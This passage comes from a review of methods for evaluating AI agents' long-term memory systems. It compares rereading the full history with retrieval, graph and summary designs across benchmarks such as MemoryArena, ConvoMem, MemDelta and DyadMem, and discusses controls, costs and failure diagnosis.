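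The researchers then changed only how the retrieved material was presented. An extra call to the language model picked out any standing rules from the notes and put them at the top. Success on stated rules rose from 52.6% (10 of 19 scored responses) to 94.7% (18 of 19). The starting figure is higher than 35% because this was a separate run and the results vary a good deal. Using the extra call to write a general summary instead didn't help, with a score of 40.0%.

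Some of the improvement from displaying the rules may have come from the heading above them, which included an instruction to apply them even if the request didn't mention them. The heading above the general summary had no such instruction. The model's general instructions already included it, but the reminder may have helped. In the longer histories with similar topics, success rose from 42% to 67% with the general summary and to 79% with the rules displayed, so much of the gain there came from having any summary.

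In MERIT's pilot, similarity search returned the latest value in 55 cases on the hard tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the ignore rate, a name that is often inaccurate. The search tended to return the old value along with the new one, and the transcripts show agents choosing the old value, averaging the two or asking the user which was right. Many of these cases are failures to update, and a few may only be errors by the program that traced the values.

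Tasks that needed several facts give clearer evidence because none of the facts had changed. Even with the full transcript, agents left out at least one necessary fact in up to half of these tasks. They tended to use the facts closest to the wording of the request.

As memory systems improve, failures to use available evidence may make up a larger share of errors. Shen and colleagues sorted the errors in Mem2ActBench by cause and found that weaker systems mostly failed to retrieve the evidence. Cases where the agent had the evidence but didn't use it were much more common among stronger systems, although failed retrieval was still the largest category.

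### Separating memory from skill

An agent can fail a task for reasons other than memory, such as bad reasoning, bad planning or an earlier mistake. Reviewers of the MemoryArena paper raised this objection, and it applies to every test in this section. An agent can even fail because of good judgement. When Claude Opus 4.8 asked a supervisor to approve some changed refunds in MERIT, it pointed out that the only support for the new amount was its own earlier messages, which repeated what the customer had said. A customer who keeps renegotiating a refund resembles a fraudster, so the caution may be right, but the scoring program records it as a failure.

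For someone choosing an agent, the mixture is no problem, since they need the memory and the skill together. It is a problem for anyone who wants to credit the memory. The usual reply is to use matched controls. If the agent, tools, tasks and marking stay the same and only the memory changes, then any difference beyond chance comes from the memory. An oracle control also shows how much of the possible benefit a memory system delivers:

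$$\text{Share of possible benefit} = \frac{S_{\text{memory}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

In Mem2ActBench, the best search method provided (30.7 − 10.0) / (53.8 − 10.0), or 47%, of the benefit of perfect evidence. This share is a fairer measure of the search than the raw score of 30.7, because the agent's limited skill lowers the oracle score too. GPT-5's scores on the five probes can't serve as the oracle in this formula, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than the one the memory systems used.

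Matched controls work well in MERIT, where success rates are close to zero without memory and, on the hard tasks, usually 100% with the full transcript. Opus 4.8 scored 75% with the full transcript, which suggests that something other than memory is holding it back. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% under the same conditions.

The method works less well when the agent can barely do the task. In MemoryArena, He and colleagues tried an approximate oracle control, giving the agent the correct results of earlier steps and short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose by 1.6 percentage points in shopping, 5 in travel and 16 in mathematics. For web search, which started at 6%, the paper reports a gain of 5 points, but in the public exchange with reviewers, He and colleagues reported a gain of 54 and said search improved most. Neither document explains the difference. If the gain was 5 points,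 the agent would fail most searches even with nearly perfect memory, but if it was 54, poor access to earlier results would explain most of the failures.

The reviewers also asked whether early mistakes were spoiling the later steps. He and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier results with correct ones, without the descriptions, and success rose by at most one point in every setting they tried. Early mistakes alone therefore probably don't explain the low scores.

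*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of memory using the same GPT-5-mini agent, tasks and marking. With MemoryLake, which their company sells, the agent completed 12 of 20 physics chains. It completed 9 with the full history, 8 with similarity search and 6 with Mem0. In travel, it completed none of the 30 groups with any of the four memories, and in shopping it succeeded once in 600 attempts across all four. Scores this close to zero can't show whether one memory is better than another. The agent completed enough physics chains for a difference to appear, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small to establish a winner.

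Changing an agent's memory system can also affect more than what the agent remembers. An agent using Mem0 at first completed none of 20 web searches, because Mem0's service rejects entries above 100,000 tokens and the agent's records of its searches were often longer. After the researchers shortened the entries, the agent completed three. The zero is a fair result for the original setup, since a developer who connected Mem0 the same way would get it too, but it doesn't measure how useful Mem0's memories are once stored.

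## Does reading the whole history again count as memory?

In several of the experiments so far, the strongest baseline was an agent with no memory system. Agents that reread the full transcript completed every hard task in MERIT's main experiment, and except on web search tasks, no system in MemoryArena clearly beat rereading. If the shopping agent finds Station Road by reading every chat since March before each reply, a tester who scores only its behaviour has to give it full marks. Many researchers object that such a test measures reading rather than memory.

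### Where researchers draw the line

Papers differ on whether putting the full history in the context window counts as memory. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 11 memory methods it compares. Uddin and colleagues describe answering this way as a test of a model's "intrinsic long-context memory". But a table in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) lists long context under "No memory".

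The case for counting rereading as memory is that the agent still has a write step and a read step, since its software must save the transcript between sessions and fetch it for each request. Rereading also differs only by degree from some designs that are generally called memory. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), a summary replaces the agent's earlier context, but the raw history stays on file and the agent can search it. That agent stores the same text as a rereading agent and reads less of it. It is hard to say how much less an agent must read for its design to count as memory.

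Du, by contrast, argues that a longer context window enlarges working memory but doesn't provide selective retrieval, storage that lasts across sessions, or controls such as deletion. Du is right that the window lacks lasting storage, but the agent's software provides it by keeping the transcript. A tester can check deletion directly, whatever the agent's design.

In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask of current benchmarks, "Are we testing memory or just context length?" By their figures, the histories in the LoCoMo and MemBench benchmarks fit in a 128,000-token window, while LongMemEval's longer ones don't. Their objection to short tests is a good one, but it leaves open whether an agent that could reread a very long history would be remembering.

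### Do long windows hide a missing ability?

The best-known argument against counting rereading as memory comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. In one storage test, the AI meets several fictional people and must recall their hobbies after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

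Hendrycks and colleagues call long windows and RAG "capability contortions", meaning that developers use a strength to make up for a missing ability. They argue that long windows are inefficient and expensive, can overload a model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of context. They also argue that RAG masks the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

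Whether an agent can reread days or weeks of history depends on how fast that history grows. Pakhomov and colleagues estimate that an hour of chat a day for four weeks produces about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 48 hours of chat would produce about 170,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window. An agent working at 50,000 tokens an hour would produce 2.4 million tokens in 48 hours, which is too many to fit. Rereading the whole history is therefore feasible over this span for most people who chat, but not for busy working agents.

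The zero also depends on what counts as part of the system. The new-session rule excludes an agent that still has the original text in its window, but it doesn't settle whether software may save the transcript and load it again. ChatGPT already had saved memories in 2025, and with them switched on it would probably have passed some of the items, such as remembering how a user likes to sign off emails. Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably rule out workarounds because they want to compare a machine's abilities with a person's one at a time, but a user who just wants a parcel of coffee to arrive has no reason to exclude them.

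Rereading the whole history can hide a weakness in an agent's memory only in tests where rereading works. If rereading gets slower, more expensive and less accurate as the history grows, a tester can detect this with longer histories.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, instead count something as true memory only if it changes the model's weights. They compare an agent with stored text to a person who has written a lesson in a diary and benefits from it only when they look it up, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it everywhere. On this view, search and notes are no more true memory than rereading is.

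Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose a field has *k* concepts and some rule determines what happens when any two of them meet. An agent stores *n* worked examples, each covering one pair. With those examples to look at, its model gets at most a share *c* of the unseen pairs right. To reach an overall accuracy *g*, higher than *c*, the agent needs at least

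$$n \geq \frac{g - c}{1 - c} \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent has to store at least 3,713 of them. A suitable learner that changes its weights could need far fewer, because its requirement depends on how complex the rule is instead of how many pairs there are.

The theorem does not apply if the model can work out the rule from the text in its window, since *c* may then reach the target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computation. They even call retrieval "the right choice to ship", because people can inspect and reverse what is in an external store. The theorem is more useful to a tester for predicting a difference in behaviour, which a test with enough unseen combinations would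 show without anyone having to decide what true memory is.

### Rereading against Mem0

Pakhomov and colleagues built ConvoMem, a set of 75,336 questions, to find out when a chat assistant needs retrieval at all. Each history contains 2 to 300 conversations. The questions cover facts about the user, things the assistant said, changed facts, preferences, missing information, and unstated connections. In one example of an unstated connection, a user who broke an ankle a week ago asks what to do at the weekend.

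On facts about the user, rereading started at 94.7% and Mem0 at 77.5%. At 300 conversations, rereading scored about 84% and Mem0 61% when the answer needed one fact. When it needed six, rereading still scored about 83%, but Mem0 fell to 25%. On preferences, rereading scored between 77 and 90% and Mem0 between 30 and 45%.

Rereading the whole history was still more accurate than retrieval at 300 conversations, although the paper's subtitle is *Why Your First 150 Conversations Don't Need RAG*. By then, a response based on rereading cost about nine cents and took 23 seconds, compared with around a tenth of a cent and three to seven seconds for Mem0. The figure of 150 is a judgement about when rereading becomes too expensive and slow, and elsewhere the paper puts the switch to Mem0 at 50 to 100 conversations. Mem0 was also the only finished retrieval product in the comparison, and it has done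 worse than plain keyword search on other tests, so a better system might have closed much of the accuracy gap.

Pakhomov and colleagues also tried reading the history in blocks of ten conversations, extracting what was relevant from each block and answering from the extracts. At 300 conversations, this method scored 70.8% on unstated connections that depended on one message, compared with 63.5% for ordinary rereading. On those that depended on two messages, it scored 57.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary rereading.

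Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, ran a similar comparison with newer models and calculated the running cost. In their memory system, built on Mem0, GPT-5-nano extracted the facts and GPT-5-mini answered from them. They compared it with GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each reading the whole history. PersonaMem v2 tests whether answers stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences.

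| Benchmark | Average history, tokens | Mem0 | GPT-5-mini, rereading | GPT-OSS-120B, rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 102,000 | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

On LongMemEval, Mem0 reduced each history to about 2,900 tokens of facts, and much of what it lost was detail. One user increased their yoga from twice a week to three times, but the memory returned only the earlier figure. This kind of extraction preserves habits and preferences better, which probably explains the small gap on PersonaMem v2.

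The GPT-OSS column shows that how well rereading works depends on the model doing it. Huang and colleagues found the same with three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On LoCoMo, rereading scored between 59 and 69%, close to the best of the other methods. On LongMemEval's shorter histories, it scored 11 to 19%, while the best method for each model scored 54 to 67%. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open models scored only 19 to 38% on LongMemEval with the full history. An agent built on one of these models can have everything it was ever told in its context and still be unable to use it, so it should score low on a functional test.

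### What Spencer found at three and nine weeks

The studies above compare rereading with one or more memory designs, but mostly don't follow the same users as their histories grow. Spencer did this with invented users. The experiment covers five memory designs:

- **Curated map:** a page of notes with a fixed maximum size. A language model maintains it and drops material when the page is full.
- **Similarity search:** an unlimited store of records.
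- **Graph:** linked facts, with each third-party claim attached to whoever made it.
- **Simple hybrid:** notes that a program compiles from the graph.
- **Layered hybrid:** the graph plus a dated record of every event. A language model writes a page of notes from both, and the system also searches the graph for each question.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all the questions. With 14 users and short histories, the layered hybrid scored 96.8%, the map 94.2%, the graph 93.2%, search 91.0% and the simple hybrid 89.5%. Rereading the whole history scored 97.9%. Its lead over the layered hybrid was not statistically significant under the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, but was clear under a second judge, DeepSeek V3.2.

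Six other users had nine weeks of history, and Spencer tested their agents at three points. This test did not include the simple hybrid. The last column covers only questions about the earliest material.

| Design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 | Early facts, week 3 to week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% | 96% to 72% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% | 89% to 70% |
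| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% | 94% to 100% |
| Layered hybrid | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 100% throughout |
| Rereading | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 99% on average |
| No history | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% | not reported |

The curated map led the memory systems at week 3 but was well behind the graph by week 9. It had dropped old facts to make room for new ones. Rereading kept nearly all of them, so the age of the facts wasn't the problem. Search also did badly on early facts, although it had deleted nothing, because similar newer records crowded out the old ones. The graph's overall rise to 90% may be partly due to easier questions at week 9, since rereading improved by 6.5 points over the same period.

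The change in ranking between the map and the graph is fairly consistent across users and judges. Under the main judge, the graph gained on the map between weeks 3 and 9 for five of the six users, and the gap didn't change for the sixth. Under the second judge, the graph gained for all six.

The comparison between rereading and the layered hybrid at week 9 is much less settled. The main judge scored the hybrid higher, 93.2% to 88.9%, but the second judge scored rereading higher, 84.0% to 80.2%. The hybrid read only about half as many tokens per question with no clear loss of accuracy, though that count excludes the processing needed to write the memories.

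This experiment supports only tentative conclusions. Spencer, the sole author, designed the layered hybrid after seeing how an earlier version failed on the 14 short histories, and released it as a software library. The six long histories are the fairer test because they came later, but they cover only six synthetic users, four of them from the same template. Every result also depends on one answering model.

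These nine-week histories came to only about 5,200 tokens, or 13 pages. At the rate Pakhomov and colleagues estimate, an hour of chat a day would produce that much in under two days. The map lost old facts because the history was much larger than its notes, which took up only about 1,200 tokens. A map with a larger page would presumably keep facts for longer but eventually lose them in the same way.

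### What rereading costs

Suppose a user and an agent exchange 1,000 turns, each adding 500 tokens to the history. On turn *t*, a rereading agent processes 500*t* tokens. Over the whole exchange, it processes

$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1000) = 500 \times \frac{1000 \times 1001}{2} \approx 250 \text{ million tokens.}$$

The history reaches only 500,000 tokens by the end, which fits in a million-token window. An agent that reads a fixed 6,000 tokens per turn processes 6 million in all, about a fortieth as many as one that rereads the whole history every turn. Doubling the number of turns doubles the total for the fixed read but roughly quadruples it for rereading. *The Library Theorem* (2026) derives the same pattern for any agent that scans an unorganised store at every step. With a good index, the total grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

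Counting the tokens the memory agent uses to write its memories narrows the gap. In the LongMemEval runs by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, extraction used about 3.2 tokens for every token of history, which here would add 1.6 million and bring the total to 7.6 million. Writing can use many more tokens than this. The more careful of Spencer's two writing procedures used 4.6 times as many tokens as the other and made about half as many errors.

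The larger correction is for repeated text. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 90% less for the opening part of an input when it matches a recent request, because they can reuse the earlier processing. In this example, all but 500,000 of the 250 million tokens are repeats, so rereading costs as much as about 25 million full-price tokens, or a little over three times the memory agent's total.

If every full-price token costs the same, the memory agent becomes cheaper overall after about 30 turns without the discount and about 286 turns with it. The discount applies only while the provider still has the processed text, so a user who returns once a day may pay full price each time. The start of the input must also stay the same, so memory systems, which retrieve different passages for different questions, benefit less.

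Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit instead considered a history that stays fixed at 100,000 tokens while questions are asked. Rereading it costs 2.7 cents for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one. Mem0 costs 4.4 cents to set up and 0.13 cents per question, so it becomes cheaper at about the tenth question. After 20 questions, Mem0 has cost 7.0 cents and rereading has cost 9.5 cents.

But Mem0 got only 49% of those questions right, while rereading got 82%. After 20 questions, the cost per expected correct answer is 0.71 cents for Mem0 and 0.57 cents for rereading. Mem0 doesn't match rereading on this measure until about the 37th question. The calculation also counts a wrong answer as worth nothing, when it can cause a loss, such as a parcel sent to Mill Lane.

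### Longer histories instead of a ban

A functional tester can allow rereading and still find out where it stops working. The tester keeps the same facts and questions, adds unrelated sessions until the history reaches 50,000, 500,000 and then 5 million tokens, and runs every agent at each length. The report should give accuracy at each length, the delay before each answer, and the total cost, including writes. A rereading agent will probably do well at 50,000 tokens. At 5 million, it has to drop most of the history or find another way to retain it, unless its context window is far larger than the million tokens that are usual today.

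Tests of this length already exist. BEAM goes up to 10 million tokens and LongMemEval-V2 to about 115 million. When Tavakoli and colleagues ran BEAM in 2025, Llama 4 Scout was the only available model with a 10-million-token window, and they left it out because it needed too much computation. If a later model could reread 10 million tokens quickly, cheaply and accurately, the practical objections to rereading would no longer apply at that length, and it would be correct to give the model full credit.

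Researchers seldom report efficiency in a way that allows this comparison. Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems and found that researchers had reported accuracy for all of them but some measure of efficiency for only 21%. Kim and Koch (2026) report both in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* They gave Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, different numbers of retrieved passages for the same 1,100 BEAM questions. Reducing the passages from ten to three cut the tokens processed by 68% and lowered the average score from 48.9 to 43.4 out of 100. Increasing them from ten to 20 nearly doubled the tokens and added only 2.4 points.

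With three passages instead of ten, scores fell by 7.3 points on questions that had an answer and rose by 11.4 points on those where the model should have abstained. The average hides these opposite changes, which is another reason to report abstention separately.

With figures like these, the choice between rereading and a memory system depends on the user's limits. Someone who needs an answer within ten seconds can't use ConvoMem's rereading agent at 300 conversations, however accurate it is. A law firm that would lose far more than nine cents from a wrong answer might accept the 23-second wait. The crossing point also has to be measured again for each model, because *MemDelta* found that changing the model can reverse which method does better.

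Hendrycks and Xu can't tell from the reported cost whether the model itself has learned anything. To find out, the tester can run the agent again without its transcript, notes or database. If the agent still knows about Station Road, the address is in its weights. This is also a functional test, since it changes only what the agent receives.

Withholding the transcript also makes sense when the real service would withhold it. If the coffee shop deletes chats after 30 days, the tester should delete them on the same schedule. An agent that relies on rereading would then no longer have the address by June.

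## When one system scores higher, is its memory the reason?

A memory test scores a whole agent, and two agents rarely differ only in their memory. Suppose one shopping agent correctly sends the June parcel to Station Road and another sends it to Mill Lane. The first may keep better notes. But it may also have a model that interprets dates more accurately, search software that fetches ten passages instead of three, instructions that mention changes of address, a more lenient judge, or a much larger budget.

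Comparing whole agents can be misleading about the effect of memory. Waseem and colleagues tested 2026 models on six-step shopping tasks, with no memory and with Mem0. Adding Mem0 raised the share of steps completed from 30.6% to 37.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17.8% to 34.3% for GPT-5.5, but made almost no difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash (22.9% without it, 22.8% with it). Because Opus without memory still scored higher than Gemini with Mem0, comparing only those two results could make Mem0 look harmful.

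A tester can credit a higher score to the memory only if everything else about the two systems is the same. This is hard to arrange because a memory system usually comes with its own search software and instructions, and often with a second language model that writes the memories.

### Changing one part at a time

*MemDelta*, published in June 2026, applies this rule to the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, whose histories average about 115,000 tokens. Each experiment uses the same questions, instructions and judge to compare setups that are meant to differ in only one part. For every question, the test program starts with an empty memory, feeds in the history and gives the model whatever the setup returns. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, wrote and graded the answers in this table.

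| What the model receives | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the history | 500 | 2.2% |
| Random passages | 500 | 3.2% |
| The agent's own notes, up to 4,096 tokens | 100 | 42.0% |
| Ten passages found with MiniLM | 500 | 47.2% |
| The entire history | 500 | 49.8% |
| Ten passages found with an OpenAI embedding model | 500 | 53.4% |

MiniLM is a small open embedding model, the part of a search system that converts text into numbers for matching. Replacing it with OpenAI's model, with the rest of the code unchanged, raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about four times in a thousand.

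On the question about the user's commute, for example, the search with MiniLM returned a passage that mentioned "an hour each way" in another context, and the model repeated it. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found the 45-minute trip. After the replacement, accuracy rose by about 11 points on facts the user had stated in one session and on questions that spanned several sessions, but it stayed the same on facts that had changed and fell by 5 points on things the assistant had said.

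On 88 questions, Mem0, which has a language model extract facts from each conversation, scored 72.7%, while plain search with MiniLM embeddings scored 61.4%. This 11-point gap can't be attributed to fact extraction alone, because Mem0 also used a different embedding model, from OpenAI. When the plain search used an OpenAI embedding model too, it scored 73.9%.

The last two scores differ by one question, 65 correct answers against 64. This removes the evidence that extraction helped but doesn't show that extraction is useless. The 90% interval for Mem0's advantage runs from −10.8 to +8.4 points. The 88 questions also cover only two of the benchmark's six types: 68 ask about a single fact the user had stated, and 20 combine several sessions. None concern changed facts or the timing of events, where extraction might help most. The embedding models also differed slightly, with Mem0 using an older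 one from OpenAI.

The sample was small because Mem0 needed about two hours and over 1,000 model calls to process each history, at a cost of at least 50 cents. The plain search took about a minute and cost one cent. Mem0 also crashed or returned nothing on 12 of the first 100 questions, and *MemDelta* leaves those out. Judging by the order of the questions, ten of the 12 were among the 30 multi-session questions, which were hard for every setup. Counting all 12 as wrong would lower Mem0's score to 64%. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the idea of extraction, but someone who has to run the software would want to count them.

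Even a careful design can include a mismatched comparison. *MemDelta* reports that the agent's own notes scored about five points lower than the MiniLM search, but it tested the notes on only the first 100 questions and the search on all 500. On the 70 single-session questions used to test both, the notes scored 58.6% and the search 75.7%, a gap of 17 points.

The last experiment kept the setups and changed the model that answered. The search in these runs used MiniLM.

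| Model | Questions | Search | Entire history | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% | −30.7 |

A researcher who tested only one of these models would have concluded that rereading is about as good as search, clearly better, or far worse, depending on the model. Sonnet's low score came mainly from refusals. On 188 of the 300 questions, it replied that it couldn't find the information. For example, it gave this reply when the user asked for the name of a Spotify playlist, even though the history contained the answer, "Summer Vibes".

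*MemDelta* attributes this to the length of the text. When Sonnet was given a shorter history of about 47,000 tokens, it refused 41% of questions instead of 63%, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 38%. However, this run used only 100 questions, and they were probably easier, since Sonnet's score with search was also higher on them (61.0% against 44.7%). The shorter history therefore explains only part of the rise.

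The three models also answered different mixes of questions, which alone could have caused the reversal. This seems unlikely for Gemini. On 88 of the 100 questions in Gemini's run, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.2% with the entire history and 61.4% with search, so those questions aren't generally easier to answer by rereading everything.

These are older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and *MemDelta* doesn't give a version for Claude Sonnet. The sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current models, but Waseem and colleagues show that the choice of model still changes how much a memory system helps.

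### How far a controlled result carries

Waseem and colleagues gave each of their three models the same 40 tasks, three times with each of three memory systems and three times without memory. They kept the instructions, the limit on retrieved records and the scoring the same. Mem0's gains with GPT-5.5 and Opus were larger than chance would explain, but there was no gain with Gemini. It is fair to conclude that Mem0 helped two of the three models on these tasks.

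Fetching more material doesn't explain the differences. Acontext, which turns past sessions into descriptions of skills, supplied 14.7 records per task, compared with 11.4 for Mem0. But an automatic check counted 15% of Acontext's records as used, compared with 84% of Mem0's in the runs where Mem0 returned anything. The check is a rough measure because it relies largely on shared wording.

One result also depends on software that has little to do with memory design. In each of the 120 runs that combined GPT-5.5 with the third system, Hindsight, the code connecting them fell back at least once on a simple search for shared words. The 12.5-point gain in those runs therefore reflects Hindsight plus the fallback.

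A design's advantage can disappear when the task changes. Huang and colleagues put different memory designs into the same agent and tested them on conversations and practical tasks. With the model Qwen3-32B, a store that links facts in a graph scored 68.3% on LoCoMo, while keyword search scored 48.7%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the same graph completed 23.1% of the tasks, hardly more than the 22.4% completed without memory. The best ALFWorld result, 32.1%, came from a design that condenses past attempts into short strategies. This design significantly beat keyword search (21.6%), but its lead over no memory was within the margin of error. It has no equivalent for conversations, so it was not tested on LoCoMo.

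Settings can matter as much as designs. In the same study, fetching more passages improved answers on LoCoMo but reduced success in ALFWorld, where the strategy memory lost about seven points when the agent received five entries instead of one. Fetching the same number of passages for every system removes one difference, but that number may still suit some designs better than others. Even with other conditions equal, the systems differed greatly in speed, with the graph taking 29 seconds per LoCoMo question and keyword search taking 2.4.

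Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) provide evidence that memory design can matter a great deal when the model stays the same. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, they used MemoryAgentBench to test the built-in memory of several frameworks (software kits for building agents), all running the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Overall scores ranged from 6.1 to 23.8 out of 100.

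Most of that range, however, comes from one setting in OpenAI's kit, which scored 6.1 when it kept very little recent history and 20.6 when it kept the most. The model also affected scores. The framework that scored 23.8 reached 30.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a better model doesn't change the ranking of designs, but they tried the better model with only one design and ran each setup once. Their results show that the arrangement of memory can make a large difference, but they don't show that it matters more than the model.

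### Finding the step that failed

After a matched comparison shows that a memory system helps or hurts, a tester can inspect the system's internals, if its design allows, to find out why.

Garg and colleagues built MemFail for this kind of diagnosis. When a memory system has led to a wrong answer, an LLM judge examines everything in storage and what the search returned. It checks, in order, whether any trace of the fact is in storage, whether the fact's important details are intact, whether the search returned it, and whether the model used it correctly. The first check that fails determines whether the error is classified as a failure of storage, summarising, retrieval or reasoning, respectively.

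For example, a system reads that Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. It stores that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When the tester asks whether he will build one at 5 out of 10, the model can only guess. This counts as a failure of summarising. In another case, the memory includes the fact that Marek gives his carved coin to friends of seven years. The user has known him for eight, but the model answers, "Probably — but not guaranteed." This is a failure of reasoning, because the memory contained the rule the model needed.

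The test material targets particular weaknesses, and the four systems failed in different ways.

| Test material | Example | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a condition, spread over several sentences | Gideon paints sailboats in teacups only when a childhood keepsake makes him wistful | Summarising drops or alters the condition |
| Several preferences that are all true | The user wears a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat, and asks what to pack | Retrieval returns only some of them |
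| Long descriptions of a person | Yuki refuses shellfish because it gives her hives | Summarising loses details; Mem0 often never stores them |
| Chains of facts | Espresso leads to a phone call, which leads to a day trip, and so on | Retrieval misses a link |

StructMem, which stores facts in a graph, did well on chains but very badly on coexisting preferences, and Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Averaging over the four kinds of material would have hidden this difference. Storing the original text unchanged can't lose a condition, and this approach did best on conditional facts. It was weak on chains and preferences, where the search has to find several separate statements.

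If these diagnoses are right, they should predict which repairs work, and they did so in part. Fetching more memories clearly helped with coexisting preferences, where retrieval was the problem, and did little where summarising had already lost the detail. But it also did little for the chains, where retrieval was also the problem. Using a stronger model to write the memories brought no improvement on most tasks and sometimes made results worse.

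The order of the questions also affects the diagnosis. If a fact was never stored, nobody can tell whether the search would have found it, so fixing storage may reveal the next fault. The boundary between storage and summarising is unclear. Garg and colleagues count a failure as summarising when some trace of the fact is stored but a condition is missing. Yet they label one such example, about a pet that watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, as a storage failure. On 100 examples that people also graded, the judge chose the same category as they did 98.4% of the time, and every disagreement was between neighbouring steps.

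Correct answers need the same scrutiny. When asked about the colour of blood in air, one system retrieved a note about fortune cookies. The model still answered "bright red", from general knowledge. Scoring only the final answer would have wrongly counted this as a success for the memory.

### Good answers from incomplete memories

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares how accurately a model answers from memories it manages itself and from a correct set it is given. The benchmark has 61,210 questions about 3,065 simulated series of conversations. In the full process, the model reads one session at a time, writes down what is worth keeping and updates its memory store. For each question, it then selects up to 16 entries and answers from them. In the oracle control, it receives exactly the entries that annotators marked as necessary. The difference in accuracy is what the model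 loses by having to manage its own memory.

The 16 open models averaged 90.6% when given correct memories and 47.7% in the full process, and the four proprietary models averaged 91.2% and 57.4%. Answering was therefore not the main difficulty for most models. The drop alone doesn't show which stage caused it, as Tao and colleagues note. They also scored writing, updating and retrieval separately, and found that on average about four in five of the deletions the models proposed were wrong.

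Kimi K3, an open model, scored highest in the full process, at 74.9%, and scored 95.0% with correct memories. Yet it captured only 18.6% of the memories that the annotators thought it should. It could still answer well partly because the capture score covers every memory in every session, while a question needs only a few of them.

Lucky guessing explains little of it. Kimi's answers were both correct and supported by its retrieved memories on 69.3% of all questions, so either Kimi kept much of what the questions would ask about or the capture score missed some of what it kept. Both scores are useful to a developer, because the 18.6% alone suggests a much worse agent and the 74.9% alone doesn't show how much is missing from the store. Tao and colleagues don't report scores for models with no memory at all, so the share of questions a model could answer by guessing is unknown.

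How often a model declines to answer can also reverse a ranking. Qwen3-4B scored 43.6% in the full process and the larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 38.1%, although the larger model was better at writing, updating and retrieving memories, and at answering from correct ones. The larger model declined to answer 43.1% of the questions, compared with 16.2% for the smaller one. Every question in DyadMem has an answer and wrong guesses aren't penalized, so declining never scores better than guessing. When answers also had to be supported by the retrieved memories, the larger model led 34.2% to 31.7%, which indicates that the smaller model's higher score came from guessing more often rather than from a better memory.

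### When the score doesn't change

A memory system can also be active without changing the final score. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) studied this with a programming agent running on GPT-6 Luna. The tasks were the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which come from open-source Python projects, and automated tests checked whether each repair worked. The agent went through the full set four times without memory and four times with each of four memory setups, for a total of 2,000 runs without memory and 8,000 with it.

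The agent fixed 73.0% of the bugs without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it, a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. The four runs without memory varied more than that, from 71.8% to 75.0%. Memory raised the cost by between 9% and 293%. Because nothing else changed, we can conclude that memory's average benefit or harm on these tasks was probably smaller than about 1.6 percentage points.

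Xu and colleagues developed MemUse to find out why the score had not changed. The method follows each memory through the record of a run. A judge model reads what the agent could already see, the memory it then received and everything it did afterwards. The judge model then assesses whether the memory was relevant, accurate and new, whether it shaped an action, and whether that action helped.

Whether the judge credits a memory for an action depends on what the agent had done before it saw the memory. Suppose a memory records that a function needs a delay between retries, and the agent then adds one. If the agent had already planned the delay, the judge gives the memory no credit. If the agent had only wondered whether a delay was necessary, the judge leaves the question open. If it had only looked at the code, the judge credits the memory, because nothing else in the record had suggested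 the change.

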